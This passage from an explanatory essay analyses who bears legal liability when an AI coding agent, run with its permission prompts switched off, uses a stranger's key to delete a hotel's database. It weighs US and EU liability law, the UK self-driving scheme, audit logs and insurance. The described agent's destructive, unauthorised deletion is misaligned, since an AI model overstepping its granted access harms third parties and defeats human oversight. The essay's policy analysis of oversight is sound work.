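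Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published technical details of their models and a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the tool for a client. Most programmers have no such licence, but if Congress extended the shield to cover their use of these tools, the hotel could sue only the software company. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would instead allow product claims like those in the AI LEAD Act, while limiting some state AI laws.

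Those limits are an example of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a statute. One recommendation was that states shouldn't penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

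The effect of pre-emption on the hotel would depend on the wording. The hotel's negligence claim rests on general law, which the White House has mostly proposed to leave in place. A law written for AI, such as California's AB 316, is more likely to be pre-empted. The harness developer might also argue that the software company's carelessness was unlawful conduct by a third party. Supporters of pre-emption say that developers can't comply with fifty sets of rules. This argument is stronger for safety paperwork than for accident liability, because manufacturers of other products already face fifty versions of negligence law.

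The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The directive would have helped people prove claims based on fault. If the hotel showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what the AI did, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's action. The company could then have tried to disprove that link.

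For AI that wasn't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. People using AI privately would have faced it only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. Turning off the prompts looks like material interference.

The presumption would have made little difference to the hotel's claim against the software company, because leaving a stranger's key where an unsupervised agent could use it clearly led to the deletion. It would have helped more against the model provider, since hardly anyone outside that company could show that careless training caused a particular command. The hotel, as a business, would have benefited from the withdrawn directive even though critics thought it duplicated the EU's new product liability rules, because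 those rules compensate only individuals.

### Moving responsibility with control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes responsibility depend on who is in control of the car. It creates what Reed and colleagues call "effectively a driving test" for the vehicle. If a car passes, the government authorises it, and a company with enough money and competence becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". That company, usually the maker or the software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

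While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives. That person becomes responsible again after the car issues a "transition demand" and allows enough time to take over. They remain responsible throughout for matters such as insurance.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. This means an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find out whether the software or the human made the mistake.

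| Self-driving cars in Britain | Possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| An authorised company answers for the driving | The harness developer answers for the agent's actions |
| The car must drive as safely as a careful, competent human | The agent must be as safe as a careful, competent programmer |
| The car warns the person and gives them time to take over | The harness issues a rare, clear prompt and waits for an answer |
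| The person stays responsible for insurance | The user stays responsible for keys and backups |
| The insurer pays the victim, then seeks repayment | The same |

A harness developer could serve as the authorised company. It controls the permission settings, can update the product and usually has more money than its users. A model provider that sells to other companies for use in their harnesses would be less suitable, because it doesn't decide which commands need approval.

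Bypass mode would never pass the test. A regulator might authorise an agent in auto mode, inside a sandbox and with limited keys. A user who then switched to bypass mode would be like a driver who had taken back the wheel. The software company's insurer would pay the hotel and would have little chance of recovering the money from the harness developer. If the same deletion had happened in the authorised mode, the insurer could seek repayment from the developer. This would encourage users to stay in the authorised mode and developers to make it reliable.

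Deciding what counts as safe enough is difficult. Auto mode easily beat the paid testers in Anthropic's August study, but the legal test for a car compares it with a careful driver, and a careful programmer guarding live data would presumably do better than those testers.

A more basic objection is that cars do one job on public roads, while an agent's work varies with every request. A test on one company's code may reveal little about how the agent would behave on another's. The best reply is for a regulator to approve particular uses instead of whole products. It could allow an agent to edit files in a project folder but not to delete cloud databases. This would be slower and more expensive than it sounds, because harnesses and models change every few weeks and each significant change might need another test.

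The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. Legislators could copy this offence for AI agents without adopting the rest of the scheme. Developers could then advertise an agent as able to work unsupervised only if they accepted responsibility for that work.

### Records of who did what

Any rule that assigns responsibility by control requires evidence of who had control. The public still doesn't know which approval setting was on at PocketOS. The evidence would be even weaker in the hotel's case, because the agent used a valid key to the hotel's own database. The hotel's logs would show a deletion that the hotel had apparently requested.

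The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in to online services, warned NIST that when an agent uses a person's credentials, the logs can't show which of them acted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, adds that anyone who obtains an ordinary API key can use it, and that companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

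IMDA would also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a named person. For an accident in bypass mode, the most useful records would be these:

| Record | Who could keep it | Dispute it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The permission setting, and who last changed it | Harness developer | Whether the user, an employer or an old script turned off the prompts |
| Each prompt, the answer and the time taken | Harness developer | Whether anyone was really reviewing commands |
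| The instructions the model received | Harness developer or model provider | Whether the model ignored a restriction or never received it |
| The agent's identifier, sent with each request | Platform | Which agent deleted the data, and for whom |
| Where the agent found the key | User | Whether anyone had meant to give it access |

How long a person takes to answer a prompt matters because approval fatigue can make approvals misleading as evidence, as NIST also warns. A log of 300 approvals at one second each proves that someone was present, but not that they were paying attention.

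Some proposals would use the records to prevent harm as well as explain it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's permissions to a person's declared intention. In a related design from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, users delegate limited powers that others can verify and audit.

IMDA's framework includes a working example from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential listing the records the agent may use and the most it may pay. Secure hardware blocks anything else and records the attempt in a log that is hard to alter. A credential limited to the software company's own cloud account would have protected the hotel's database, provided the harness checked it before every command, even with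 the prompts turned off.

These ideas remain voluntary, and NIST's work on them is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-proof logs and the link between an agent's action and a human's authorisation as open questions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST followed it with blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

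The project begins with agents inside organisations, where the owner can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The software company's agent was of this second kind to the hotel, so parties like the hotel, which have the least information about an accident, would be the last to benefit.

Records make it much easier to blame the right party, though they don't determine who should pay. This may be why companies would resist keeping them. Reed and colleagues observe that better monitoring produces better evidence against the company that does it, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Courts could counter this incentive by presuming that the prompts were off, or that the harness was at fault, if the company responsible for the record couldn't produce it. The EU's product liability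 directive already creates a similar presumption when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because a full session log may contain source code, passwords and customers' details. But most of the dispute over bypass mode is about settings, times and identifiers, and a company can keep those for years without keeping every conversation.

### Insurance

A clear rule is of little use to the hotel if the party it makes liable can't pay. Compulsory insurance solves this problem for cars, and in October 2020 the European Parliament proposed something similar for high-risk AI. Operators would have been liable even without fault and would have had to carry insurance, with limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The Commission left this out of its 2022 proposal, and compulsory insurance for coding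 agents is still only an idea.

If the software company had to carry such a policy, its insurer would pay the hotel, up to the limit. The premium would also give the company a reason to be careful. In the earlier invented example, each bypass-mode session with a live key causes an average loss of $20, so a developer who ran 1,250 a year would cause an average of $25,000 in losses. A key that couldn't delete live data would prevent nine accidents in ten and reduce the average to $2,500. An insurer that knew this could charge a company that used such a key about $22,500 a year less.

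Insurers don't have those figures, because they have few past claims to study and the products change before the data accumulates. They also fear that many customers will have the same accident at once. One bad update to a popular model could cause thousands of agents to make the same mistake in an afternoon, whereas a house fire in one city doesn't make a fire in another more likely. Policy limits would contain some of this risk, and governments could cover the most extreme losses, as several do for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

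Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. A company that is covered if an employee deletes a stranger's database by hand could therefore be uninsured if the employee's AI agent deletes it.

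Standard American general liability policies usually exclude lost electronic data, so the software company would need a technology or cyber policy that covers other people's losses. It should check whether that policy excludes claims involving AI before any claim arises.

A few insurers see an opportunity instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and links its insurance to independent audits against that standard. Fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they supported the laboratory that became UL, whose safety mark still appears on electrical goods.

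An insurer that writes its own standard could make it too easy to meet in order to sell more policies, though it would then have to pay for the accidents. The greater problem is that a certificate covers the agent as the auditor tested it, and a user who turns off the prompts is running a different configuration. A certificate would be useful for bypass mode only if it listed the permission settings and kinds of access it covers, and if the insurer could verify after an accident which ones were in use.

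### The case for leaving it to contracts and the courts

These proposals may all be unnecessary. The products are changing faster than legislators can work. A law drafted in early 2026 around permission prompts would have assumed that a person normally approves each command, but by November new interactive sessions of Claude Code generally started in auto mode. Companies such as Railway and Replit have also responded to accidents without a new law.

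Courts have dealt with new machines by extending old principles. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms under existing private law. Reed and colleagues cite the draft in their discussion of when people are responsible for the agents and machines they use. Such a statement can reduce uncertainty while leaving the rules open to change, and a judge can consider details that no statute would anticipate, such as whether a prompt was readable.

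Contracts also work reasonably well between businesses that know what they are buying. A company that wants protection against lost data can pay more for it, choose a host with delayed deletion or buy insurance. A law that made harness developers pay for every lost database would raise prices for all their customers, including those who use bypass mode only in an empty container.

This argument is much weaker for the hotel, which had no chance to negotiate with anyone. The hotel also can't wait for the courts to develop the law, because judges can do that only through the cases that reach them. Apparently none of the four accidents described earlier produced a lawsuit, and a $100,000 claim against several companies could cost more to fight than it is worth.

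The rule against recovering purely financial losses is a particular problem. It sensibly prevents claims from multiplying until they bear no relation to the original mistake, as they could if the hotel's guests missed a wedding and the wedding's caterer then lost a later booking. The hotel's loss is different because the agent destroyed something the hotel possessed and had to pay to rebuild.

A legislature could deal with this by treating the deletion of someone's data as damage to their property, without changing the rest of negligence law. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 moves slightly in that direction by confirming that a digital thing can be property even if it doesn't fit the traditional categories. But Parliament had mainly crypto-tokens and similar assets in mind, and a database of reservations probably wouldn't qualify. Under a broader rule, the hotel could recover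 the cost of rebuilding its records from a careless software company, though the guests and the caterer still couldn't recover their own losses.
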